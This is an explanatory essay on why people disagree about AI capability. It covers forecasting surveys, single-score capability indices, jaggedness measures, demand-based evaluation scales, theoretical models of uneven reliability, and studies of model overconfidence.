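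The groups differed most on a question about METR's time horizons. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long the time horizon at an 80% success rate would be by the end of the year, and when it would reach eight hours. These were the median answers:

| Group | Time horizon at the end of 2026 | Year it reaches eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
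| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |

The three groups nearly agreed about 2026, so they didn't have very different views of how good the systems already were. They disagreed about what would happen next. Going from 3 hours to 8 takes about 1.4 doublings:

log₂(8 / 3) ≈ 1.4

Someone who held both of the public's median views would therefore expect each doubling to take at least seven years. The experts' medians imply a doubling about every two and a half to three years, which is also a sharp slowdown from the seven months or so implied by their forecast for 2026.

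A difference between the groups doesn't show which is right. Murphy and colleagues plan to compare the accuracy of experts and the public as the answers become known. So far, a few results suggest the public's forecasts were too low. Claude Mythos has already passed the public's forecast for the end of 2026. The public also expected the best FrontierMath score to be only 50% by the end of 2030, while the experts expected 75%. The best score had already reached 40.7% by the end of 2025. But the experts' forecasts may also prove too low, as they did in the 2022 tournament.

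### Two groups using different products

People may also disagree about what AI can do because they have used different systems. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports that Andrej Karpathy made this argument on X in April 2026. He thinks one group tried the free version of ChatGPT or its voice mode and formed an opinion from its silly mistakes, while the other uses the strongest models for professional work in programming, mathematics and research. At the time, those models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.6, used in harnesses such as Codex and Claude Code.

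Both groups could be right about the product they know, but wrong if they assume that the other group's product works the same way. Karpathy wrote that voice mode would fumble the "dumbest questions", while the best paid version of Codex could spend an hour reorganising an entire codebase. The groups also use AI for different things, so they might form different impressions even of the same model.

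Surveys of AI use fit this account but don't test it well. Pew Research Center's *What the data says about Americans’ views of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in September 2025, 21% of American workers did at least some of their work with AI, while 65% used it little or not at all. Karpathy's second group was therefore probably a small minority at the time. In the YouGov poll, people who used AI a lot were more likely to think it was better than humans at all three types of question. Using AI may have taught them what it could do, or they may have used it a lot because they already thought highly of it.

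Anthropic's employees are an extreme case of people with access to strong tools. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a report from Anthropic, found that 59% of its staff said a task takes them a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of American adults who use AI at work. Better tools or the kind of work they do could explain the difference. The staff may also be overestimating the time they save, as the programmers in METR's first trial did.

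None of these figures separates free products from paid ones. A better test would randomly give people one or the other for a few weeks, then ask both groups to predict how well the same named model will perform. If Karpathy is right, the groups' opinions of "AI" should differ much more than their predictions for that model.

His account can't explain all the disagreement, because even one strong model can be very uneven. Two people paying for Claude Fable 5 could still form opposite opinions of it if one gave it code and the other pictures.

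### Experts who disagree with each other

Experts also disagree widely among themselves. A quarter of the LEAP experts gave AI more than an 81% chance of substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it less than 30%. Across all the questions for which Murphy and colleagues broke down the variation in forecasts, differences between experts accounted for 51% of it, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

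Some experts on each side cited a well-informed person to support their forecasts. The optimists often cited the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis. In January 2025, he said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and might do so within a year or 18 months. One of the sceptics cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes. In June 2025, he said, "We're very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the problems.

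OpenAI presented its Navier–Stokes proof 15 months after the second statement. If mathematicians accept the proof, the president was badly wrong about how far AI was from solving one of the problems, despite knowing them far better than most people. Hassabis correctly predicted which problem would be solved and was only slightly too early about when, but a rival company's system produced the proof. His prediction is therefore better evidence that he understood where the technology was heading than that he judged his own company's system correctly.

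The leaders of AI companies also disagree with each other. The Forecasting Research Institute quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who predicted in January 2025 that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. In August that year, Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten years, possibly nearer five. It is too early to judge either prediction, and Amodei's could be hard to judge even after 2027 if AI's abilities are still uneven.

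Company leaders have seen unreleased models, so they may know more than outside experts about what the strongest systems can do. They also benefit if customers and investors believe those systems are strong. Employees may share some of their leaders' optimism. Sacher and colleagues found that 91% of Anthropic's employees expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults.

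This view does not represent AI experts in general. LEAP found hardly any difference between the forecasts of its computer scientists, economists, industry experts and policy experts. Murphy and colleagues made 408 comparisons between these groups, and 32 showed a statistically significant difference, when about 20 would be expected by chance. Only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for one of five leading AI companies, so the panel could easily miss a difference between those companies and everyone else.

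### Does knowing the subject help?

We might expect people to judge AI best in their own line of work. In YouGov's *One in five American adults under 30*, 49% of American workers said AI definitely couldn't do their job as well as they can, but only 23% said this about most other people's jobs. Including those who said "probably" raises the figures to 70% and 56%.

Workers know parts of their jobs that an outsider would overlook, so they could be right that AI would struggle with those parts. But they also have a reason to want to be hard to replace. They can't all be right, because if AI can't do the jobs of the 70%, it can't do most people's jobs, and the 29% who thought it definitely or probably could are wrong.

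Knowing a subject should at least help people to spot wrong answers. Most ChatGPT users interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) said they could spot them, especially on subjects they knew. One looked for wording that seemed "weird", which is a poor guide when a model can write a wrong answer fluently. These are people's own accounts of their skill, and they don't contradict the poor results of the participants tested by Steyvers and colleagues, who mostly lacked specialist knowledge.

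Experts can spot an AI system's mistakes and still misjudge how much it helps them. The programmers in METR's first trial knew their projects well and rejected most of the AI's suggestions, but they thought it had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

Machine learning experts were no better at predicting the result of that trial. They expected a larger time saving than the programmers did, perhaps because they didn't know the projects.

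AI researchers have also underestimated AI systems. Most of the co-authors who predicted how Claude Opus 4.8 would handle the engineering in the study by Kirgis and colleagues were much too pessimistic. They knew a great deal about language models, but a model's performance on shorter tasks may have been a poor guide to how it would do on a six-day project.

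## Can an uneven profile be summed up in one score?

There is no agreed score for AI's overall strength, which makes it harder to say who judges that strength best. Any such score depends on how much each of a model's uneven abilities counts. Epoch AI publishes a score for general capability, and researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed one for unevenness.

### A score for jaggedness

Benchmarks use different units, such as marks out of 15 or percentages, so Morris and colleagues first convert each result into a distance from the human average:

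z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread around their average. A z of 1 means the model is one standard deviation better than the average person, and a z of −1 means it is one standard deviation worse.

The method then caps z at a limit such as 3, so a model that is 12 standard deviations above the human average gets a 3. Without a cap, one superhuman skill could outweigh all the others in the combined score. On a task that no person can do at all, the human standard deviation would be zero and z would be infinite.

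The capped values for all the tasks make up the model's jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index, J, is their standard deviation:

J = √( Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² / N )

Here zᵢ is the capped value for task i, z̄ is the average of these values, and N is the number of tasks. If a model is equally far from the human average on every task, J is 0.

Morris and colleagues give an example using two of Google's models. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1 is the older set of visual puzzles that ARC Prize used to test o3.

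| Model | Test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the two values of z:

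Gemini 2.5 Pro: average (1.99 − 1.02) / 2 ≈ 0.49, index (1.99 + 1.02) / 2 ≈ 1.50

Gemini 3 Pro: average (2.29 + 0.47) / 2 = 1.38, index (2.29 − 0.47) / 2 = 0.91

By these numbers, the newer model is stronger and less jagged, mainly because it improved much more on the visual puzzles. Morris and colleagues use the two benchmarks only as an illustration and don't endorse them as a measure of jaggedness.

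### How the choices change the index

This example does not show that Google's models are becoming smoother. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already scored 13.20 out of 15 on AIME, so its successor had little room to improve. Even if Gemini 3 Pro had answered every AIME question correctly, its z for mathematics would have been only 2.50, and its index would have fallen to 1.01. A system with perfect scores on both tests would still have an index of 0.47, because the highest possible z is 2.50 on AIME and 1.57 on the other test.

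Adding a third task could reverse the result without any change in the models. Suppose both models are two standard deviations below the average person at reading clocks. With that task included, the index is 1.70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.76 for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model is then slightly more jagged, because the gap between its clock reading and its other abilities is wider.

The index also depends on the cap. Lowering the cap from 3 to 2 reduces Gemini 3 Pro's index from 0.91 to 0.76 but leaves Gemini 2.5 Pro's unchanged. Morris and colleagues admit that any cap is somewhat arbitrary and suggest linking it to something meaningful, such as the level that only 1% of people reach (a z of about 2.3). A cap also hides further progress on tasks where a model has already reached it.

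The human baselines in the example come from different kinds of people. Morris and colleagues describe the AIME baseline as expert, since people who enter the competition are good at mathematics, but they don't describe the puzzle baseline this way. Most adults would probably solve very few AIME problems. If both models reached the cap of 3 when compared with ordinary adults, their indices would rise to 2.01 and 1.26. A model's score can also depend on its harness, so a different harness could change the index too.

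Morris and colleagues suggest three ways to choose the tasks: by cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, by practical skills such as writing and coding, or by what people actually use models for. Theories of human cognition usually have 10 to 20 main categories, a manageable number, but it isn't clear that a model's results on them predict how useful it will be at work. Lists of practical skills are easier to interpret but can be very long, such as a European list with about 14,000 skills.

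The index could still be useful for comparing models on a fixed and varied list of tasks, but it can't show which tasks a model is good at. A model with z values of 2 for mathematics and −1 for pictures has the same average and index as one with those values swapped, although the two models suit different people.

### Why a single score might work

The best argument for a single capability score is that models which do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. So a model's rank on a coding test predicts its rank on a mathematics test nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another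 coding test.

Epoch AI's figure measures how consistently models that do well on one benchmark also do well on another. It is compatible with the correlation of only 0.42 between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, which measures how far the same tasks are hard for both models.

When many benchmarks are correlated, statisticians can look for a common factor, one underlying quantity that accounts for much of the variation in scores. Suppose there are n benchmarks and every pair has the same correlation r. One common measure of the factor's share of the variation is

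share = (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

For ten benchmarks with a correlation of 0.73, the share is about 76%. If the benchmarks were unrelated, it would be 10%, the same as a single benchmark's share.

Studies of real scores find something similar. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 79.4% in a set of recent leading models. That factor accounted for as much variation as 9.53 separate benchmarks, while the largest factor in random data would rarely account for more than 1.79 benchmarks' worth. No second factor passed the same comparison with random data.

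Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a lower share, about half. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different models and benchmarks and Epoch AI estimated missing results. But in all three, one factor was much larger than any other.

### How Epoch AI calculates its score

Averaging each model's benchmark scores would be unfair, because models are tested on different benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) used 1,324 results for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Old models had mostly been tested on benchmarks that are now too easy, and new ones had been tested on benchmarks where the old ones would all have scored zero.

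They therefore estimated each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, using one equation:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer tries different values of C, D and α until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Two models that have never taken the same test can then be compared through other models whose tests overlap with theirs.

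The scale needs a fixed point, so the researchers gave WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The table shows their predicted scores on WinoGrande and on an invented, harder test:

| Test | α | Difficulty | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 1 | 0 | 83% | 93% |
| Invented test | 4 | 2.2 | 8% | 86% |

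The same difference in capability produces a 10-point gap on one test and a 78-point gap on the other. Someone who saw only one of these results could think GPT-5 was a small improvement or an enormous one, depending on which they saw.

Capability values calculated this way fit the real scores quite well, accounting on average for 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 results and 81% on those with more than 40. But the researchers fitted the equation to these same scores, so the percentages measure how well one number summarises known results and don't show how well it would predict new ones.

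METR's time horizons provide a better check. Ho and colleagues estimated how time horizon depends on capability using about 60% of the models with a time horizon, then tested the relationship on the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data. Combining many tests therefore seems to capture something that a typical test misses. However, newer models have both higher capability and longer time horizons, which makes a strong relationship more likely.

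The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with newer data and a more convenient scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI scores only models with results on at least four benchmarks. A score means little by itself, and there is no maximum, but differences between scores can be compared. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

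In theory, ten points represent the same amount of progress anywhere on the index, but this depends on the equation as well as on the models. Costa showed this with six models tested on both MMLU and a harder version, MMLU-Pro. Differences between the models were about 1.3 times as large on the harder test in percentage points, but about the same on both tests in log-odds, the scale that the equation implies. Neither scale is uniquely correct, so whether two gains count as equal depends partly on which scale is chosen.

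### What one number leaves out

Ho and colleagues gave each model a single score because the approach was simple, though they don't believe one number fully describes a model. They also looked at where the score's predictions failed. Claude models tended to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves pictures. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

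Epoch AI found the same pattern when it looked for a second factor, which was high for models that were good at using computers and completing long tasks but poor at pictures and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, so Epoch AI named the factor "Claudiness". It was only slightly larger than expected by chance, and the remaining factors looked like noise.

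The index can therefore mislead someone with a particular job in mind. Epoch AI warns that a specialised model may get a low score despite being very good in its field. It now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 would do as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160.

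The choice of models also affects how strong the common factor looks. In a school with pupils aged 6 to 16, height and spelling ability are closely correlated because older pupils are taller and spell better. Among pupils of the same age, the correlation might nearly disappear. Similarly, almost any test will rank a model from 2025 above one from 2019. Epoch AI acknowledges that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to correlate more strongly for this reason. A single score is therefore better for following progress over several years than for choosing between two models released in the same month.

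The ADeLe Team, which favours a different approach, also objects that factor analysis can only find abilities on which the tested models differ. If every model can do something, or none can, that ability won't appear as a factor, however important it is. The team points out that earlier studies found three, one and two factors in language models, and blames the disagreement on changing models and a narrow choice of tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* similarly acknowledges that the single factor it found may be a sign that popular benchmarks mostly test the same thing.

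The ADeLe Team goes too far, though, when it calls it inconsistent to believe both that models have only a few underlying abilities and that they are jagged. Consider three invented models:

| | Mathematics | Counting objects in pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50% | 20% |
| Model 2 | 70% | 30% |
| Model 3 | 90% | 40% |
| Average person | 30% | 95% |

The two tests rank the models in the same order, and one factor accounts for all the differences between the models. Yet every model is very jagged compared with people, since it is better at mathematics and much worse at counting. A common factor describes only how models differ from each other, so a single score can be good for comparing models but useless for comparing them with people.

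The reason scores rise together also matters, and Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs all the tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each one separately. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

The two worlds would differ on tasks that developers haven't worked on. In the deep world, a model with a high score should be good at those too, while in the contingent world its score would be a poor guide to how well it does them. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding doesn't seem to have made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. A better test would use an unusual task that no developer had trained for, but outsiders don't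 know what is in the training data.

### Matching a model to a question

In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) rate what each question demands and use those ratings to predict whether a particular model will answer it correctly.

They wrote 18 scales for this purpose. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual a question is and how long it takes. Each scale runs from 0, meaning the question doesn't need the ability at all, to "5 or more". In an example from their 2025 preprint, a child sees Sally put a marble in a basket and leave. Anne then moves the marble to a box. Working out where Sally will look might be a 4 for understanding other minds but a 0 for working with quantities.

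GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. On a sample of questions, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models and defined a model's ability on each scale as the level of demand at which it answers half the questions correctly. They counted only questions that don't demand more of any other ability.

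Ability defined this way depends less on the choice of questions than an average score does. Llama 3.1, a large model from Meta, correctly answered 62% of a set of natural science questions, which corresponded to an ability of 4.3. According to the preprint, repeating the hardest questions hundreds of times would bring the average below 40%. The ability would still be 4.3, because the model would do just as well at each level. The ability score also doesn't depend on other models, whereas an old model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index can change slightly when new models are added.

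The ratings can explain results that look contradictory. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 had abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 on the three reasoning scales. It answered 90.5% of the questions in GSM8K, where a typical question is rated no higher than 2 on any of these scales, but only 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, where the ratings are around 4 or 5. Zhou and colleagues would say that the model can reason up to a certain level, whereas someone who saw just one of these scores might conclude that it could reason, or that it couldn't.

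The name of a benchmark can also be misleading. GPQA demands less reasoning than the easy part of OlymMATH but also requires a lot of scientific knowledge, and the same model scored slightly lower on it (59.1% compared with 61.8%). MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculations, turned out to depend mainly on finding the right details in the text.

To test whether the ratings could predict success, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each model. The program saw only a question's ratings, along with how easy the answer was to guess, and estimated the chance that the model would answer correctly. They measured accuracy with the AUC, here the chance that a question the model gets right receives a higher estimate than one it gets wrong:

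| Questions to predict | AUC |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 |

Predicting from a model's average score gives an AUC of 0.50, no better than guessing, because every question gets the same predicted chance of a correct answer. That baseline is very easy to beat, and a fine-tuned language model that read the questions was a stronger one. It did about as well as the full set of scales on familiar tasks, but its AUC fell to 0.79 on new tasks and dropped further on new benchmarks. Using fewer scales or classifying questions in other ways gave worse predictions than the full set.

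The predictions came from programs trained on thousands of each model's answers, not directly from its 18 ability scores. They show that a question's demands help predict how a model will do on it, but a person who had only the model's ability scores might not predict as well. The study tested models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and o1. It used only text questions, so it can't explain why a model miscounts mugs in a picture. Few of the questions were above level 5, and testing stronger models will require harder ones.

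Comparing a model's abilities with a question's demands on each scale can reveal a likely failure that an average hides. In the preprint's example, a model has four abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model's average ability is 2.25 and the average demand is 1.25, yet the model will probably fail. The question requires a 4 on the second scale, where the model has a 2, and its strength on the third scale can't make up for that.

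### Equal averages, different rankings

Suppose two systems have these abilities on scales like those of Zhou and colleagues:

| | Mathematics | Programming | Reading pictures | Average | Best | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| System B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Two AI systems, A and B, can be equally strong on average even though A's best ability is stronger than B's best and B's weakest ability is stronger than A's weakest. Each of these three comparisons could be the right one for somebody.

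When a job needs several abilities at once, the weakest of them often decides the result, and weaknesses in other abilities don't matter. Writing a program to plan delivery routes takes mathematics and programming. A scores at least 3 in both, but B scores only 2 in mathematics, so A is the better choice. Turning a sketch of a web page into working code takes programming and reading pictures. B scores at least 3 in both, but A scores only 1 in reading pictures, so B is better for that job.

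The average seems more suitable for a help desk that gets equal numbers of separate questions about mathematics, programming and pictures. But equal average abilities don't guarantee equal results. Suppose the chance of a correct answer follows the same kind of curve as before, 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − demand))). The share of questions that each system answers correctly then depends on how hard the questions are:

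| Demand of every question | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 70% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 35% | 30% |

On easy questions, A's extra ability at mathematics adds little, because it would get nearly all the mathematics questions right anyway, while its weakness with pictures makes it get many picture questions wrong. On hard questions, most of A's correct answers are in mathematics, where its ability is well above every other in the table. A, the less even system, is therefore worse than the other for easy work but better for hard work, although their averages are identical.

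A system's best ability matters most when people can choose what to use the system for. A mathematician who wants help with a proof doesn't need it to read a clock. But someone who wants to replace a whole office needs a system without serious weaknesses. LEAP's definition of AGI is close to this standard because it covers nearly all non-physical work.

Morris and colleagues also associate general intelligence with a "floor" below which none of a system's abilities fall, but they warn against watching only the floor. A system with a few very strong abilities could change some industries long before it was good at everything. A sudden improvement at finding software flaws could also be harmful even if the system remained poor at other things, though Morris and colleagues think a complex attack would rarely depend on a single skill.

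A company that can use both systems can give the mathematics to A and the pictures to B. Its combined abilities are then 5, 3 and 4, and it can answer 70% of the help desk's questions at level 3 instead of 50%. It needs to know both profiles to do this, because the averages don't show which system is better at which kind of question.

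## Does unevenness itself make overall strength harder to read?

Most people have seen a system do only a few things, so they don't know its full capability profile. Some of their mistakes about its overall strength come from chance in what they saw. A simple model can show how much more chance matters when a system's abilities are uneven.

### Judging from a few tasks

Suppose a system's score on any task has two parts:

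score = overall strength + task-specific part

Overall strength is the same for every task, while the second part changes from task to task. Scores vary between systems with a variance of 1, and r is the correlation between the scores on any two tasks. Strength then accounts for a share r of the variance, and the task-specific part for the remaining 1 − r. If someone averages the scores on k randomly chosen tasks, the typical error in her estimate of strength is

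standard error = √((1 − r) / k)

The table shows three cases. The middle one uses the median rank correlation that Epoch AI found between benchmarks.

| Correlation between tasks | Typical error from one task | Tasks needed for an error of 0.2 or less |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 3 |
| 0.73 | 0.52 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 13 |

These numbers show that strength is harder to read when abilities are uneven. Telling systems apart is even harder, because overall strength also varies less between systems when r is low. Reducing the error to a fifth of that variation takes 3 tasks if r is 0.9 and 25 if it is 0.5. These numbers don't show how many tasks a real user needs to see, because the model ignores luck within a task, and single questions correlate less than whole benchmarks do.

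In this model, people are as likely to guess too high as too low. If a hundred people each judged a system from different random tasks, many would be badly wrong, but their average would be about right. Unevenness therefore makes individual guesses less reliable, but a consistent error in one direction must have another cause.

One such cause is unrepresentative examples. Suppose someone sees only the best of a system's results on ten tasks. If the task-specific parts of the results follow a normal distribution, she will overestimate the system's strength by about 0.49 on average when r is 0.9, and by 1.09 when r is 0.5. Seeing more results selected in the same way won't help. The selection causes the error, but the greater unevenness at the lower r more than doubles it. If a system were equally good at everything, the choice of examples couldn't mislead anyone about its strength.

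The other cause is assuming that abilities are as closely correlated as they are in people. In this model, the best estimate of strength from a single score is that score multiplied by the correlation, r. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5, but someone assumes it is 0.9. After seeing a score of 2, she will estimate the system's strength at 1.8 when the best estimate is 1.0. After a score of −2, her estimate will be too low by the same 0.8. She will also be too confident, expecting her guess about another task to be off by about 0.44 when it will typically be off by 0.95. The respondents in Vafa and colleagues' study seemed to make this kind of mistake.

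Like a common factor, r only describes differences between systems, so it leaves out any weakness that all of them share.

### A map with hidden gaps

The sampling model assumes that people see random tasks. Most users give a system similar tasks day after day, so they need to know how reliable it is on those tasks. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), by an economist at the University of Toronto, examines what happens when users can't observe that reliability.

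Gans imagines all possible tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The system knows the right answers at points scattered randomly along the line. For a task between two of these points, it estimates the answer by drawing a straight line between the two known ones. The right answers wander at random along the way, so the estimate gets worse further from a known point. At distance d from one end of a gap of length X, the expected squared error is

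error = d(X − d) / X

The error is zero at both ends of the gap, highest in the middle, and averages X/6 over the gap. Using the system is worth 1 − error/q to the user, where q is the error she can tolerate, and not using it is worth 0. She knows how good the system is on average but not where its gaps are.

A bridge illustrates the problem. Its spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, and longer spans are more dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but someone who walks across covers 80% of the distance on long spans. The average span under her feet is therefore

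0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

If she can tolerate an average of 6 metres, she will take false reassurance from the simple average. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. In the full model, where known points fall at random, the gap around a typical task is twice as long as the average gap. A benchmark with one question from each gap would therefore measure only half the error users experience.

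A firm that relies on this benchmark will adopt the system too early. If λ is the number of known points per unit of length, the benchmark results will favour adopting the system once q is at least 1/(6λ), but the firm's workers won't benefit on average until q is at least 1/(3λ). Between those two values, managers see good scores even though the system causes workers more trouble than it saves.

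The same benchmark can reward the wrong improvements. Suppose a developer can add one support to a 10-metre stretch of the bridge that has spans of 2 and 8 metres. Putting it in the middle of the long span would leave spans of 2, 4 and 4 metres, and would reduce the average span under a walker's feet from 6.8 metres to 3.6. Putting it in the middle of the short span would leave spans of 1, 1 and 8 metres, and would reduce the walker's average only to 6.6. The benchmark would score the two improvements equally, because the simple average is 3.3 metres either way.

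Gans also uses the model to explain why surprising failures continue while benchmark scores rise. Doubling the number of supports gives spans of 1 and 4 metres. The simple average falls to 2.5 metres and the walker's average to 3.4. Both have halved, so the bridge is much safer, but the walker's average is still 36% higher than the simple one. The ratio stays the same only because the new supports follow the old pattern. A developer who worked on the worst gaps first could reduce it.

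### Learning where a system works

If the user could see the expected error for each task, she could use the system only where the error was below q. Suppose that using the system for every task would just break even. By Gans's formula, a user with this information would then use it for about 60% of her tasks and gain about a third of what a perfect system would be worth. The information is most valuable at this break-even point.

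Real users have to learn by trying tasks and checking the answers. In Gans's model, the user assumes that the AI is about equally reliable on similar tasks, and she always tests the task she is least sure about. Gans proves a limit on how uncertain she can remain after a given number of checks. The limit falls slowly if many features of a task affect reliability. Under one common assumption about how smoothly reliability changes, halving the limit takes about four times as many checks if two features matter and 64 times as many if ten do. Someone who fills in the same form every day can therefore learn much faster than someone who asks about everything.

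Gans calls this result a "speed limit" on learning, which is slightly misleading. The theorem guarantees that a user who tests systematically will learn at least this fast, but it doesn't prove that nobody can learn faster.

Few people test so systematically. A cautious user gives the system only tasks she already believes are safe. If a new version improves at other tasks, she won't find out, and may underestimate it for years. Gans calls this the "abstention trap", and the manager in Dreyfuss and Raux's theory who never tries AI is in a similar trap. The cautious user can more easily discover improvements close to her usual tasks, because if the system does better than she expected on one task, she will become more willing to try similar ones.

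All these conclusions are proved from the assumptions, not measured. The doubling of error in particular depends on how benchmark questions and users' tasks are spread along the line, and real ones may be spread differently. Humanity's First Exam, for example, selects questions that AI systems fail, so it probably errs in the other direction.

A later version, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), states the condition more generally. An organisation loses more than the benchmark suggests exactly when the tasks it most often gives the system are the ones the system handles worst. The benchmark can therefore overstate or understate how well the system will perform for a given organisation. Suppose a system gets 95% of translations and 60% of invoices right, so that it scores 77.5% on a benchmark that counts them equally. It will get 67% of tasks right in an office where 80% of the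 work is invoices, and 88% in one where 80% is translation. Gans recommends that developers publish scores for each category of task, so that organisations can apply their own weights.

This would fix the problem in the example, but subject categories might not be enough. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) argues that benchmarks mostly measure a task's technical difficulty and leave out the difficulty of doing it inside an organisation. A single score that mixes different working conditions can then hide consistent weaknesses. An office could know the score for invoices and still be disappointed if its own invoices need approval from three departments.

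### Can systems predict their own failures?

Users would have less to learn if a system could warn them before attempting a task it was likely to fail. The models in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* were overconfident about single programming tasks, and two further experiments tested whether experience corrects this overconfidence.

In one experiment, researchers offered each model nine programming tasks in a row. The model could decline a task or accept it, gaining $1 if it succeeded and losing $1 if it failed. Each model could solve about half the tasks, so accepting all of them would earn nothing on average. GPT-4.1 stayed very overconfident, and its profits stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half the tasks, and its profits rose. It had hardly improved at telling which tasks it could solve, but it had become more cautious about the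 ones it was less sure of.

In the other experiment, models estimated their chance of success after every step of a longer programming task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went along, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested newer models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. An agent estimated the chance of success before another agent running the same model attempted the task. A third reviewed the finished fix and made a new estimate. The AUC shows how well the estimates separated successes from failures, with 0.50 for guessing:

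| Model | Average estimate after the attempt | Actual success | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished work didn't improve the estimates and may have made them slightly worse, though these differences could be due to chance. In one case, the estimate rose from 45% before the attempt to 82% after the reviewer saw a fix that looked plausible but failed. Similarly, in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident but no more accurate.

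Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewing agents to look for bugs before giving an estimate. This lowered the estimates and brought them closer to the actual success rates. For GPT, the estimates fell about equally for right and wrong fixes, so lowering every estimate in line with past results would have worked better. For Claude and Gemini, the estimates fell more for wrong fixes, but the difference could be chance.

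Some of the overconfidence may come from the benchmark. In OpenAI's audit, human engineers judged 34% of the public tasks to be broken. If the sample had the same share, and the tests wrongly rejected a good fix on every broken task, this would explain all of Claude's gap, but only 34 of GPT's 38 points and 34 of Gemini's 55. The second assumption is extreme, because some of the broken tasks had tests that were too lenient.

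Other recent models are overconfident too. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on tasks done by typing commands into a computer. The larger model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success by 13 percentage points, and the small model Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set of tasks, all the models lowered their estimates, but not by enough, so the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points.

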